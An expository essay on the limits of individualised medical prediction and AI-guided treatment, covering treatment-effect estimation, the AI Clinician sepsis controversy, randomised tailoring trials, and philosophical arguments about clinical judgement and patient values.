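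That happens to a minority of patients. *Loss function influence on hyperparameter optimization for observational healthcare prediction models* (2026) compared models tuned to different measures of accuracy. Many differed strongly in their predictions for individuals, yet they generally agreed on more than 70% of classifications. For the remaining patients, up to three in ten, the category depended on a technical choice that they and their physicians would not normally know about.

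### Predicting an outcome and predicting a treatment's effect

A risk estimate does not by itself support a treatment, because a patient may have a high risk of dying that no available drug reduces. *Precision medicine in sepsis* (Martin-Loeches and Zhang, 2026) distinguishes prognostic information, which estimates how a patient will fare under a given standard of care, from predictive information, which estimates how the benefit or harm of a treatment differs between patients. Sepsis researchers have sorted patients into biological types with different death rates, but those differences alone do not show that any type needs a different drug.

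Differences between patients in how much a treatment helps or harms them are called treatment effect variation. For one patient, write *Y*₁ for the outcome with the treatment and *Y*₀ for the outcome without it. The individual effect is

*Y*₁ − *Y*₀.

The patient either gets the treatment or does not, so only one of the two outcomes ever happens. Patients with a stable, long-lasting condition can try two treatments in turn, which comes close to a direct comparison, but nobody can do this with strokes or deaths. What researchers can estimate is the average difference among patients with recorded features *x*:

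E[*Y*₁ − *Y*₀ | *X* = *x*].

A randomised trial can estimate this average by comparing treated and untreated patients with features *x*, but it does not reveal the individual effects behind the average. If 10 more patients in 100 survive on a drug, the drug may have saved 10 and harmed nobody, or saved 30 and killed 20, and the trial results would be the same either way.

Even so, developers often call this average an individual effect. *Personalizing Maintenance Rituximab in Follicular Lymphoma* (2026) describes a public website that plots a lymphoma patient's "individualised" effect beside the population average. *Individualised treatment effects of corticosteroids in IgA nephropathy* (2026) used machine learning to estimate how much steroids would help each patient with this kidney disease. To check the model, the researchers divided patients into three groups of 186 by predicted benefit,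 and estimated benefit differed between the groups. This check is sensible and suggests that the model can rank patients to some extent, but it tests three group averages, so it cannot confirm the figure for any one patient.

### Why trials say little about small groups

Suppose a trial gives a drug to 1,000 people and a placebo to another 1,000, and 15% of the drug group and 20% of the placebo group have a stroke. The benefit is 5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.7 to 8.3. If only 200 participants resemble a particular patient, 100 in each arm, the same stroke rates among them would give an interval of about −5.5 to 15.5. For such patients, the drug could reduce strokes three times as much as it does for the average participant, or it could increase them.

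Showing that two groups respond differently is harder still. If researchers split a trial in half, the uncertainty about the difference in treatment effect between the halves is twice the uncertainty about the overall effect. To detect a difference as large as the overall effect, they need about four times as many patients, and for a difference half that size, about 16 times as many. Few trials are planned on that scale. *Hierarchical taxonomy of psychopathology and personalized mental health treatment selection* (2025) argues that few trials of behavioural treatments are large enough either, and advises against basing clinical guidelines on their findings about who benefits more.

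Searching through many features makes false discoveries likely. If none of 20 independent features affects how well a drug works, testing each at the usual 5% level still gives a 64% chance of at least one apparent finding. Martin-Loeches and Zhang also warn against concluding that a drug works differently in two groups because its effect is statistically significant in only one. The other group may simply be smaller. They want researchers to specify the comparison in advance, test the difference directly in randomised data and then confirm it in new patients. A later analysis of one sepsis trial suggested that a steroid harmed patients with a particular pattern of gene activity, but the groups were small and the finding has not become a treatment rule.

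### How a small error in risk can reverse the advice

Trials estimate effects in small groups poorly, so tailored recommendations are often based on the assumption that a drug reduces everyone's risk by the same proportion. That proportion comes from a large trial and is applied to each patient's estimated risk. Patients at higher risk then gain more, because the same proportion of a higher risk is a larger reduction.

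Consider an invented drug that cuts the risk of a stroke by a quarter and causes serious harm to one patient in 100. For a patient whose risk is *r* per cent without the drug, the net gain in percentage points is

0.25 × *r* − 1.

| Risk without the drug | Strokes prevented per 100 patients | Serious harms per 100 patients | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| 8% | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 4% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
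| 2% | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |

A patient whose risk is 20% should take the drug, and for a patient at 4% it makes no difference. If equally accurate models put the second patient's risk anywhere from 2% to 8%, the net result ranges from a loss of half a percentage point to a gain of one point, and the advice changes from no to yes. If the models disagreed by the same proportion about the first patient, they would put the risk between 10% and 40% and the net gain between 1.5 and 9 points, so the advice would not change. Tailoring is therefore less reliable near the threshold, where a personal estimate would be most useful, than for patients whose treatment was hardly in doubt.

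A single model can also support opposite decisions, depending on how the risk is calculated. Riley and colleagues give the example of a man who would choose a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 5%. The model's equation gives 5.1%, but averaging over the plausible versions of the model gives 4.7%, which means no biopsy. When two defensible calculations fall on opposite sides of a patient's threshold, the honest advice is that the model can't determine which option he should choose.

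The formula also assumes that everyone has the same risk of harm and that a harm is as bad as a stroke, though patients may weigh the two differently. The first assumption may have failed in Abaluck and colleagues' study of American veterans, where patients with the most to gain from an anticoagulant also tended to have a higher risk of bleeding. If the risk of harm rises with the risk of stroke, the patients at the top of the table gain less than it shows.

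### Schizophrenia models in new trials

Antipsychotic drugs help some people with schizophrenia much more than others, and physicians cannot reliably tell in advance whom they will help. In *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models* (2024), Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues tested whether machine learning could predict this. They used data from 1,513 patients in five international trials, with up to 217 facts about each, including symptoms, psychiatric history and blood tests. The models predicted whether a patient's symptoms would be in remission after four weeks.

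The researchers scored the models by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of remissions and the share of non-remissions that a model predicts correctly. Guessing scores 0.50. On the patients used to build them, the models averaged 0.72. On patients held back from the same trial, the average fell to 0.60. When the researchers tested models from one trial on another, the average fell to 0.54, and only 3 of the 20 pairings did better than chance. Building a model from four trials and testing it on the fifth also gave 0.54.

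Chekroud and colleagues suggested that the patients may have differed too much between trials, that the trials may not have recorded the facts that matter, or that outcomes may depend heavily on local circumstances. In *Predicting Remission in Schizophrenia Using Machine Learning*, Hieronymus, Hieronymus and colleagues (2025) found a simpler explanation, which is that a model built from 217 facts and fewer than 1,500 patients can easily fit coincidences. They used 18 placebo-controlled trials and only 33 facts, and reached an accuracy of 0.60 with as few as 384 patients. With 4,384 patients, accuracy was 0.63, and it was 0.68 on three further trials not used to build the model. When they added made-up facts unrelated to the outcome, the accuracy of one type of model fell from 0.61 to 0.53, about as low as in the earlier study.

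This reply convincingly explains why the original models failed, and it also shows that there was little to find. *Ensuring generalizability and clinical utility in mental health care applications* (2025) reached similar figures, 0.635 to 0.657, when it exchanged models between two groups of patients with psychosis. Scores in the 0.60s may help a physician decide whom to see again sooner, but they are weak grounds for choosing a drug.

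Even a model that predicted every remission correctly would not show which patients the drug had helped, because many of those who recovered on it would apparently have recovered without it. In the 18 trials, 36.4% of the patients who had a follow-up assessment were in remission on an antipsychotic and 31.1% on placebo. The true gap is probably larger, since a larger share of patients had dropped out on placebo.

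### The AI Clinician for sepsis

The best-known attempt to tailor treatment directly is the AI Clinician. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, designed it to choose doses of intravenous fluid and of vasopressors, the drugs that raise blood pressure. According to *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), the program sorts four-hour blocks of patients' records by similarity into 750 states. It sorts treatments into 25 actions, each combining one of five levels of fluid with one of five levels of vasopressor. From the records, the developers estimated how likely a patient in each state was to move to every other state after each action, and eventually to survive or die. An algorithm then found the action with the best estimated survival in each state.

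This is reinforcement learning, in which software learns which actions lead to reward. It normally learns by trial and error, but here it learnt only from past records. Each of the 750 states is a reference class, so two patients in the same state receive the same recommendation even if they differ in other ways.

Imperial BRC (2018), the London research centre behind part of the work, reported that the program's choice matched or improved on the physician's 98% of the time. Mortality was lowest among patients whose doses matched the program's suggestions. But patients who received different doses may have been sicker, so, as with the liver cancer study, this comparison cannot show that following the advice would have saved them.

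To estimate survival under the program's advice, the researchers gave the most weight to patients whose actual treatment resembled that advice. Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, found that by this method a policy of giving no drugs usually scored better than the physicians. The policy's score was based on patients who had received no drugs, and these were mostly the healthiest. Jeter and colleagues argued that the AI Clinician could benefit in the same way. If its advice differed from the physicians' treatment in the hardest cases, those patients' deaths would hardly lower its score.

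Jeter and colleagues also objected to the four-hour blocks. A patient's blood pressure can collapse, respond to a vasopressor and return to normal within one block. The record then shows a patient with normal pressure who received the drug, and the program may learn to give vasopressors to people who do not need them. Jeter and colleagues built their own version with one-hour blocks, and for one patient it recommended no treatment during hours of dangerously low blood pressure.

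Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that the re-creation used a different model and only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both fluids and vasopressors. One patient's chart from that version proves little about the original. The AI Clinician also recommended more vasopressor on average than the physicians gave, which is hard to reconcile with a bias towards doing nothing. Its designers had limited it to treatments that physicians used fairly often.

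These are good answers to the charge that the program was reckless. But by the reply's own account, the records give little basis for judging who was right when the program and the physicians differed. The program's advice would change a patient's care only in those cases. In 237 of the 750 states, at most 5% of patients had received the recommended treatment.

Small samples are especially dangerous for software that picks whichever option looks best. *How Consistent are Clinicians?* (2024) summarises the concern that rarely used treatments may have high but noisy estimated values. Suppose 60% of patients in a given state survive on the common dose, and only five patients received an unusual one. Even if both doses work equally well, there is about a one in three chance that at least four of the five survive. The unusual dose then appears to have a survival rate of 80% or more, and the software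 recommends it.

Komorowski and colleagues described the program in 2019 as a proof of concept, far from ready for use as a medical device. According to the UK Health Research Authority's *AI Clinician XP1*, a later hospital study was a passive evaluation rather than a trial that assigned patients to the program's advice. In November 2026, Martin-Loeches and Zhang still cited only the association between doses that matched its advice and lower mortality.

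### Trials that randomised tailored treatment

Randomising patients between tailored and usual care avoids most of these difficulties, because researchers can directly compare how the two groups fare. Martin-Loeches and Zhang review three recent sepsis trials of this kind. All three based the tailored treatment on one or two simple measurements, and none relied on a machine-learning recommendation.

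| Trial | What guided the treatment | Patients | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAPT-Sepsis (2025) | A blood marker, procalcitonin, helped decide when to stop antibiotics | 2,760 | 0.88 fewer days of antibiotics on average; deaths stayed within the limit set in advance |
| ANDROMEDA-SHOCK-2 (2025) | The time colour takes to return to pressed skin guided treatment of the circulation | 1,467 | Better on a combined measure, mainly through shorter organ support; no significant difference in deaths |
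| ImmunoSep (2026) | Two immune markers determined which of two drugs a patient received | 276 | Organ function improved in 35.1%, against 17.9% on placebo; no significant difference in deaths |

The trials are the best evidence that tailoring can help, but the benefits are modest. In ADAPT-Sepsis, the confidence interval for deaths came close to the noninferiority limit, so Martin-Loeches and Zhang do not regard the two approaches as equally safe. In ANDROMEDA-SHOCK-2, researchers compared pairs of patients, one from each group, first on survival, then on time on life support and then on time in hospital. The tailored group won 1.16 comparisons for each one it lost, with a confidence interval of 1.02 to 1.33.

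ImmunoSep doesn't show whether the markers chose the right patients, because it compared drugs with placebo only among patients who had the markers. Patients without them might have benefited just as much, in which case the tests added nothing. To find out, researchers would have to randomise both kinds of patient, or compare selection by marker with a simpler method. Selecting patients by a plausible marker can fail. In an earlier trial, ASTONISH, the drug missed its main goal at the marker cut-off the researchers had set in advance. It looked better at a higher cut-off, but confirming that would require a new trial.

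### Is the gap between population and individual irreducible?

Toma and Yusupov (2026), in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, argue that software can tailor recommendations only up to a limit, because every medical AI learns from a population and is then applied to an individual. They imagine software that detects 95% of pneumonias on chest X-rays and correctly clears 90% of people without pneumonia. When it flags a patient, the physician cannot tell from those figures whether the alarm is true or false. Toma and Yusupov think no trial or larger dataset could close this gap between population and individual, because it comes from the nature of statistical inference, so physicians have to bridge it with their own judgement.

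They concede that a model can give a probability for the particular patient, such as an 87% chance of pneumonia, but say it cannot give certainty. This is correct, but the rest of their argument depends on a much stronger claim. If 20% of the people who have the X-ray have pneumonia, then of every 1,000 people X-rayed, the software flags 190 who have it and 80 who do not. A flagged patient therefore has about a 70% chance of pneumonia. That is information about the patient, and it is often enough to act on. In the example of the invented drug, the physician needed to know only whether the risk was above 4%, not who would have a stroke.

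A physician who expects the woman to bleed again is also reasoning from other patients, using textbooks, published studies and remembered cases. Anthony Gordon, a senior author of the AI Clinician study, told Imperial BRC that the program had learnt from 100,000 patients and remembered them all equally, while doctors particularly remember recent or unusual cases. A physician's sense that this patient is different also comes from a reference class, usually a smaller one that nobody has written down, and no physician has observed both *Y*₁ and *Y*₀ for the same stroke.

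Toma and Yusupov have a better argument when they describe what a physician notices as a patient walks in, such as the gait, the smell of the breath, a tremor in the voice or a relative's worried look. Most software receives none of this. If such signs help to predict the outcome, the physician has a real advantage. But the advantage comes from information the software lacks, so it would shrink if somebody recorded the signs, and the signs are useful only because of what happened to earlier patients who had them. The gap between population and individual is irreducible in the sense that nobody can be certain about a single case. This uncertainty limits physician and software alike, so it gives no reason to prefer either. We need experiments to find out which of them predicts better with the information each has.

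### What to check before trusting a tailored recommendation

The user should first find out whether the number predicts an outcome or the effect of a treatment. If it predicts an outcome, such as stroke or death, the estimate of the treatment's benefit must have come from somewhere else, and the user needs to know where. Often the source is a trial average, assumed to apply equally to everyone.

The next question is how many people like this patient contributed to the estimate. Riley and colleagues note that predictions are less certain for people with rare combinations of features. Toma and Yusupov propose automatic alerts for patients who fall outside the range of the training data, and cite wrist X-ray software that failed on children because their bones are still growing. For the 77-year-old woman, an estimate that used siderosis would be based on very few repeat bleeds.

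The model should also have worked on patients from other hospitals and later years, and its evaluation should report calibration as well as AUC. A review cited by Riley and colleagues judged 545 of 606 prognostic models for Covid-19 to be at high risk of bias. Martin-Loeches and Zhang recommend that a hospital first run a system silently, so that staff can compare its output with what happens to patients before it affects care.

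The estimate needs a range, and the user should see whether the range crosses the threshold at which the advice would change. Most models give only a single figure, as Riley and colleagues point out, so the user may have to ask for a range. If 60% of the plausible values lie on one side of the threshold and 40% on the other, Riley and colleagues suggest that it may be worth getting more information before acting. A range that covers only the uncertainty within one model can still be too narrow. A hospital buying a system can ask the developer how often equally accurate versions of the model would have given patients different advice.

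If the recommendation departs from the guideline, the strongest support is a randomised trial in which patients treated according to the tailored advice did better than patients who received usual care. The next strongest is a difference in treatment effect that researchers specified in advance, found in randomised data and confirmed in other patients. A recommendation without either kind of evidence may still be right, but a well-supported guideline remains the default.

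## What needs a physician's judgement?

Checking a tailored recommendation also takes judgement, because someone has to decide whether the patients whose data produced an estimate resemble this one, and whether the evidence is good enough to justify departing from the guideline. Philosophers and physicians have given four main reasons for thinking that a machine cannot take over this work. They argue that only a human can perceive what a patient needs, that rules cannot fully specify how to apply them, that any patient may have an exceptional feature the software misses, and that the right treatment depends on what the patient values.

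### Perceiving what a patient needs

In *Against the iDoctor*, the physician Kyle Karches (2018) argues that AI should not replace primary care doctors. Good care sometimes means setting a guideline aside for one patient. Recognising when to do so takes trained perception, which physicians develop by having a human body, growing up among other people and treating many patients. He argues that a machine cannot replace the physician's judgement because it has no body and no upbringing.

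One example is an elderly man whose blood pressure tablets make him so dizzy that he can no longer drive to visit his family. The guideline recommends treatment, but a physician who knows what such visits mean to people may accept a higher blood pressure.

Karches takes the premise about perception from the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of early AI. Dreyfus distinguished knowledge of facts and rules from know-how, the practised skill of responding well to a situation. A beginner at chess applies rules, while a master looks at the board and sees a good move. Early AI programs stored knowledge as explicit statements, and Dreyfus argued that nobody could write know-how in that form. Programs had trouble working out what "it" meant in the test sentence "Mary saw a dog in the window; she wanted it," though people know at once that Mary wants the dog.

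Language models now handle such sentences routinely, although they have no body and nobody gave them explicit rules about dogs. If the dizzy man mentioned his family, a model could also connect the tablets with the driving and suggest a less strict target. Karches expected AI to treat all patients with knee arthritis alike. That is true of the alerts in his own practice's record system, which prompt physicians to offer standard screening to everyone of a given age and sex, but not of software that reads a patient's whole history. The language models in Yang and colleagues' liver cancer study did stay close to the guidelines, but the researchers had told them to.

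Karches also objected that programmers must still write the rules by which neural networks learn from examples. But those rules only specify how a network adjusts itself after an error, and contain nothing about dogs or patients. His better objection is that a network, lacking human perception, may find patterns that no person would, as when Google's DeepDream program filled a photograph of President Obama with eyeballs and birds. Medical software can make similarly alien mistakes. The wrist X-ray software went wrong on a child's growing bones, which would not confuse a radiologist. This is a good reason to test software on unusual patients, though it does not show that the software makes more mistakes overall.

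Physicians may still have better information than a model. Some patients play down their symptoms and others lie. Karches says that experienced physicians learn to notice an averted glance or a stumble in speech, signs that a model misses if it receives only text. If the model also had a camera and a microphone, researchers could test whether it interprets these signs as well as a physician does. Karches gives no figures on how often physicians interpret them correctly.

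Karches also argues that a machine, however accurate it becomes, cannot have compassion in the literal sense of "suffering-with", because it cannot fall ill. But this bears more on who should be with the patient than on who should choose the dose. A physician could keep the man company in his illness while software set his blood pressure target. Karches would resist that division because he thinks compassion moves physicians to use their knowledge for the patient's good.

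A broader worry about technology underlies these points. The philosopher Martin Heidegger argued that modern technology leads people to see everything as a resource to use efficiently, so that they see a tree only as lumber. Albert Borgmann, who developed the idea, compared a hearth with central heating. Keeping a fire took skill and shared work, and it gave the household a centre, while central heating supplies only the warmth. Karches fears that AI would likewise supply diagnosis and treatment without the relationship or the skills that used to come with them. He describes convincingly what a hospital could lose, but his best examples are of human physicians under pressure to meet screening targets, so keeping physicians would not by itself prevent the loss. He also concedes that technical progress could overcome his arguments, and that patients might welcome it.

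### Rules for applying rules

Immanuel Kant made an argument about judgement that does not depend on what the machines of any period can do. As Dunn (2023), in *Reflections of Reason*, explains it, the argument is a regress:

1. A general rule covers many cases, so somebody has to recognise whether it covers the case at hand.
2. If a further rule governed that recognition, somebody would have to recognise whether the further rule applied.
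3. The same problem would arise for every rule after that, without end.
4. So nobody can apply any rule unless, at some point, they can recognise a case without following a rule for doing so.

Kant called the ability to apply theory to actual cases the power of judgement. He observed that a doctor may have learnt plenty of theory and still lack this ability. Dunn gives the example of a doctor who understands what typhoid is but fails to see that a patient has it. More rules would not help such a doctor, because people develop judgement only through practice.

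Deciding on treatment leaves a further gap because principles alone cannot specify what to do. Dunn and the philosopher Onora O'Neill agree on this, though Dunn partly disputes her reading of Kant. Dunn distinguishes a type of action from the particular act that carries it out. "Lower this man's blood pressure without making him dizzy" describes a type, and either a smaller dose or a different drug might satisfy it. O'Neill points out that the act does not yet exist when the physician is deciding, so there is nothing to compare with the rule.

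Thornton (2006) argues in *Tacit knowledge as the unifying factor in evidence based medicine* that more detailed guidelines would not remove the need for judgement, because following even a detailed instruction takes tacit knowledge, which is skill that people cannot fully put into words. Thornton draws on the sociologist Harry Collins, who studied scientists trying to copy a new kind of laser. None succeeded from written instructions alone. They needed contact with someone who had built one, partly to learn what to ignore. For example, one copy had thinner wires than the original, which looked important to Collins but made no difference.

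Sackett and colleagues define evidence-based medicine as the combination of research, expertise and the patient's values. Thornton concludes that all three rest on judgement that nobody can fully codify. If that is right, no formula for combining them could be complete. *Ethico-Political aspects of clinical judgment in opportunistic screening for cognitive impairment* describes professionals who, even with a highly formalised screening routine, had to judge if, when and how to use the tests.

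The regress does count against software that matches records to explicit rules. An alert for untreated atrial fibrillation will flag the 77-year-old woman unless a programmer has already written an exception for brain bleeds. Even with that exception, the alert will still be wrong for the next kind of exceptional patient the rule doesn't cover.

Developers train learned systems on thousands of cases and adjust them until their answers improve, instead of writing down how to recognise typhoid. Kant thought doctors sharpen their judgement in a similar way. The regress concerns rules that somebody must interpret before applying them. A computer follows explicit rules of arithmetic throughout, but a chip does not interpret an instruction to multiply two numbers any more than a neuron interprets the laws of chemistry. If running on rules in this sense ruled out judgement, it would probably rule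 out human judgement too.

Thornton also uses an argument from Ludwig Wittgenstein that is harder for learned systems to avoid. A teacher shows a pupil how to count up in twos. The pupil correctly writes 996, 998, 1000, but then continues 1004, 1008. The numbers up to 1000 fit the rule the teacher meant, but they also fit endless others. People usually continue in the same way because they share reactions and a sense of what is relevant. A model trained on the same examples may not share them. The five models that Yusufujiang and colleagues compared all learnt from the same 6,087 patients, yet their estimates of patient 195's risk of a clot ranged from 0% to 10%.

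A hospital therefore cannot assume that a model will handle an unfamiliar patient the way its staff would. But it can test the model on such patients, and physicians also disagree about unusual cases. The regress proves that someone or something must judge without a rule, but not that it must be a person.

A related argument concerns practical wisdom, or what Aristotle called *phronesis*, the ability to see what is right in particular circumstances. *From data to meaning* (2025), an essay on nursing, argues that people acquire this ability only by using it, so staff who merely consult a device may lose it. The essay mentions Lois Forer, an American judge who resigned when sentencing guidelines left her too little room to deliberate. If the warning is correct, a hospital that hands over its decisions to software will in time have fewer people who can notice when the software fails. The hospital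 would then have a reason to keep physicians exercising their judgement even if the software's decisions were better than theirs.

### Broken legs and the record of statistical prediction

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl imagined a formula that used general facts about a certain professor to predict whether he would go to the cinema that evening. The formula gave a high probability, but anyone sensible would abandon it on learning that the professor had just broken his leg. Physicians can similarly argue that any patient may have a decisive feature that the software does not take into account. A physician can notice this feature and see what follows from it, so a physician must be able to overrule the software.

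Dworkin, in *Dr AI will see you now* (2025), describes two such cases from a career in anaesthesia. At the end of one operation a needle was missing, and the patient urgently needed the breathing tube out. Dworkin had recently seen the surgeon kissing a nurse in the hospital car park, and he remembered how furiously the nurse in theatre, whom the surgeon had jilted, had torn open a suture pack. He guessed that a packet had flown out, and found it, with the needle, in a basin of blood and saline. No developer would have thought to include the kiss among a model's inputs. In the other case, a patient denied having taken cocaine, which can be dangerous under anaesthesia. Dworkin suspected a lie and warned that the drug would be fatal, and the patient admitted taking it.

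Dworkin was reviewing *Dr Bot*, in which the researcher Charlotte Blease argues that AI should replace doctors in primary care. He expects her to dismiss his stories as "anecdata". She would have a point, because physicians tell stories about the hunches that worked, and nobody can tell whether hunches help on balance without also counting the ones that failed.

Researchers have compared human judgement with simple formulas since at least 1928, and *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) reviews the results. In 1943 Theodore Sarbin compared counsellors' predictions of students' college grades with those of an equation that used only a test score and school grades. The counsellors had both, along with much other information and an interview with each student, but they did only about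 as well as the equation for women and worse for men. In a 1941 study of electroshock treatment for schizophrenia, a 30-item scale correctly predicted 90% of the remissions and the psychiatrists 52%.

Grove and Meehl found 136 studies that compared statistical predictions with clinicians' predictions about health or human behaviour. The statistical method was clearly better in 64, the two were about equal in another 64, and the clinicians were clearly better in 8. A clear difference meant, for example, being right 60% of the time instead of 50%. In most studies the clinicians had all the formula's information and more, and they never had less than the formula. The eight studies that favoured clinicians had no obvious feature in common. Grove, Zald and colleagues put the average advantage of statistical methods at about 10% in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000). *The Meta-Analysis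 of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006), which covered 67 studies of predictions by mental health practitioners, also found statistical methods somewhat more accurate.

Sarbin's counsellors had met their students but predicted no better than a formula using two numbers. Across the 136 studies, clinicians' experience made little or no difference to how they compared with the formula. These results are hard to reconcile with a common defence of clinical judgement, that experienced clinicians draw on information an algorithm can't use. One participant in *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan* (2026), for example, described combining what patients say and leave unsaid with how they look and a gut feeling formed over 20 years, and insisted that no algorithm would ever process all of it.

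Grove and Meehl reject the objection that statistics are irrelevant to a unique patient. They give the example of two six-chamber revolvers, one with five live rounds and the other with only one. Someone forced to play Russian roulette just once would still care which revolver they picked.

Extra information can make predictions worse. Suppose a formula makes a yes-or-no prediction and is right for 80 patients in 100. A physician overrules it for 20 of them, but picks them no better than at random. That turns 16 correct predictions into errors and corrects only 4, so accuracy falls to 68%. If the physician overrules it for only 5 patients and is right about 4, accuracy rises to 83%. Overruling helps only if the formula is wrong for more than half of the patients the physician picks, even though it is wrong for only a fifth of patients overall. A broken leg easily meets that standard, because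 anyone can verify it and it almost certainly keeps the professor at home, but a feeling that a patient looks frail may not.

The old studies do not show that physicians should never overrule a formula. Many were not about medicine, and the clinicians typically made a prediction for every case instead of stepping in for a few. Features as decisive as a broken leg are rare, so a study might include hardly any. But the studies show that a physician who often overrules a good formula should record the results.

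One way to divide the work is for clinicians to make the observations and a formula to combine them. The scale in the electroshock study relied on the psychiatrists' own ratings, some of them quite impressionistic, so clinicians' observations can be useful even when a formula combines them better than the clinicians do. Language models make this division easier because a physician can type in that the leg is broken. The physician can still add information that nobody has entered and see that it matters.

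### Whose goals the recommendation serves

Even a system that predicts outcomes perfectly needs a goal to rank treatments. Patients want different things, so a system with one fixed goal will give some of them the wrong recommendation. The bioethicist Rosalind McDougall made this argument in 2019 with the example of IBM's Watson for Oncology, which ranked cancer treatments. If software ranks treatments by how long patients survive, its ranking will not suit someone who would give up some months of life to avoid severe side effects. Using such software can therefore impose a goal on patients, which doctors have long been criticised for doing.

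For example, software designed to minimise the total number of strokes and bleeds would recommend the anticoagulant for the woman with the brain bleed, based on the rates that Veltkamp and colleagues found. That would be wrong for her if she regards a bleed as more than about 1.9 times as bad as a clot stroke.

A developer can fix this by letting each patient set the weight, and McDougall called for AI that is flexible about values in this way. Salloch and Eriksen (2024), in *What Are Humans Doing in the Loop?*, report that McDougall also suggested a well-designed system could prompt doctors and patients to discuss the goals of treatment. The argument therefore rules out software with a single built-in goal but allows software that asks patients about their own goals.

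The philosophers Jens Christian Bjerring and Jacob Busch argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Patient-Centered Decision-Making* (2021) that if AI comes to predict better than physicians, physicians will be obliged to rely on it. Many such systems are black boxes, meaning nobody can follow how they reached a result. Physicians cannot explain a recommendation they do not understand, so their patients cannot make a properly informed choice.

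How serious this is depends on what patients need to know. The woman can weigh the strokes prevented against the bleeds caused without knowing how the figures were calculated, and physicians already prescribe some drugs that nobody fully understands. She has more reason to ask how the software works if she doubts that the figures apply to her. A physician can tell her that the large trials excluded people with her history, but can tell her whether a model's training data also excluded them only if the developer has disclosed whose records it used.

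Salloch and Eriksen think that what makes a good explanation depends on who is asking. They suggest that some patients may only need to know that the system detects patterns in data that experts have classified. This might reassure patients, but it would not help them tell a reliable estimate from an unreliable one.

Salloch and Eriksen mainly propose that physicians should treat patients as "fellow workers", a phrase O'Neill takes from Kant. In ordinary shared decision-making, patients state their preferences. Salloch and Eriksen want them to help interpret the AI's output as well, by asking questions and testing the reasons they hear. A physician who has to justify the output to the patient has to think about it first, and Salloch and Eriksen hope this will reduce automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own evidence should have led to a different answer.

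Patients can also correct the software directly. Some programs predict who will misuse opioids, and a physician who believes the program over the patient may refuse pain relief to someone who needs it. Taking the patient's account seriously helps prevent this. But there is only indirect evidence that questions from patients reduce automation bias, mainly from general research on accountability, which found that people reason more carefully when they expect to have to give reasons. Earlier attempts to reduce the bias by making clinicians more accountable, or by telling them about it, had little success.

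Salloch and Eriksen acknowledge that some patients are too ill or impaired to take part, and leave each institution to work out the details. They also deny that their proposal would make patients liable for the outcome. They distinguish being answerable, which means being able to respond to reasons, from being accountable, which means facing consequences when a decision goes wrong.

PhilArchive, an online index of philosophy papers, lists 17 commentaries in the same issue of the *American Journal of Bioethics*. Søren Holm and Thomas Ploug begin by noting that most people accept that their car mechanic knows more about engines than they do. The comparison suggests a limit to the proposal, because a driver can describe the noise and explain what the car is for but can hardly check the repair. Michael Abramoff and Danton Char ask what to do with physicians when autonomous AI produces better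 outcomes, which casts doubt on the assumption that a physician will be there to reason with. Sebastian Porsdam Mann and colleagues consider what part language models could play in the reasoning.

### Could an AI find out what the patient wants?

A language model could at least ask the woman to choose between a 10% chance of a clot stroke and a 2% chance of a brain bleed, then raise the chance of a bleed until she found the two options equally bad. If that happened at 4%, she would regard a bleed as 2.5 times as bad as a clot stroke. This is above the threshold, so the drug would not suit her. If it happened at 8%, she would regard a bleed as 1.25 times as bad, and the drug would be the better choice.

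Software has time to ask such questions, which a busy physician may never do. Dworkin reports that Blease cites studies in which patients found it easier to talk to AI than to doctors and so revealed more. Dworkin's patient who lied about cocaine shows that asking is not always enough, but people have less reason to hide their hopes than their drug use.

Finding out what patients value is harder when they have not made up their minds. Diane's physician understood her refusal of leukaemia treatment only after several meetings. Someone in her position may form a view during the conversation, so whoever asks the questions can influence the answer. Physicians influence patients too, but a widely used model could push thousands of them in the same direction. Developers can test for this influence by changing the wording, asking again weeks later, and comparing the answers with what patients choose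 after an unhurried talk with a physician.

If the woman then makes the final choice herself, she keeps her authority over it whether a person or a program asked the questions. Software might predict what an unconscious patient would have wanted, perhaps better than relatives could, but the patient could not confirm the prediction, and it would remain unclear whether anyone had authorised the software to decide.

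### Claims about ability and claims about standing

According to most of the arguments above, a machine lacks the ability to notice the averted glance, recognise an unfamiliar case, spot the broken leg or find out what a patient values. Researchers can test each of these claims, and language models have already proved some of Dreyfus's and Karches's expectations wrong. Anyone who says that software will never do the rest has to explain what would stop it even if it had the same information as the physician.

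Claims about standing concern who is entitled to decide, however accurate the machine is. In *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight*, Omeljančiuk, Peičius and colleagues (2026) develop one such claim from the work of the physician and philosopher Edmund Pellegrino. On this view, physicians publicly commit to using their knowledge for the patient's good. Software can help work out what is wrong and what can be done, but it cannot make that commitment or take responsibility for breaking it, so a physician must decide what should be done. Omeljančiuk and colleagues accept that a physician who refused a demonstrably better tool without good reason would be failing in a professional duty.

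Omeljančiuk and colleagues also claim that AI lacks the sensitivity to recognise what matters morally in a situation, and that larger datasets will not supply it. This claim about ability needs evidence, unlike the argument from commitment, which reflects something patients may reasonably want. If the woman has another bleed, she or her family may want an explanation from the person who chose the treatment and could have chosen otherwise.

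This interest does not require a physician to make every decision. A clinic that uses IDx-DR to screen for diabetic eye disease can answer for adopting it, even though no physician reads each photograph. The interest can also be outweighed. If a machine acting alone saved one more life in 10,000, many people might still prefer a physician to decide, but probably few would if it saved one more in 20. Salloch and Eriksen note that ethicists already debate whether patients have a right to refuse AI-driven diagnosis and treatment. Such a right would protect people who want a human to decide without making everyone else forgo the benefits of AI.

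A physician's involvement would be worth little if the physician merely approved whatever the software recommended. The title of Robert Ranisch's commentary on Salloch and Eriksen, "Scapegoat-in-the-Loop?", points to a real danger. The patient could blame a physician who had no realistic chance to change the decision, and still have no one who can explain it.

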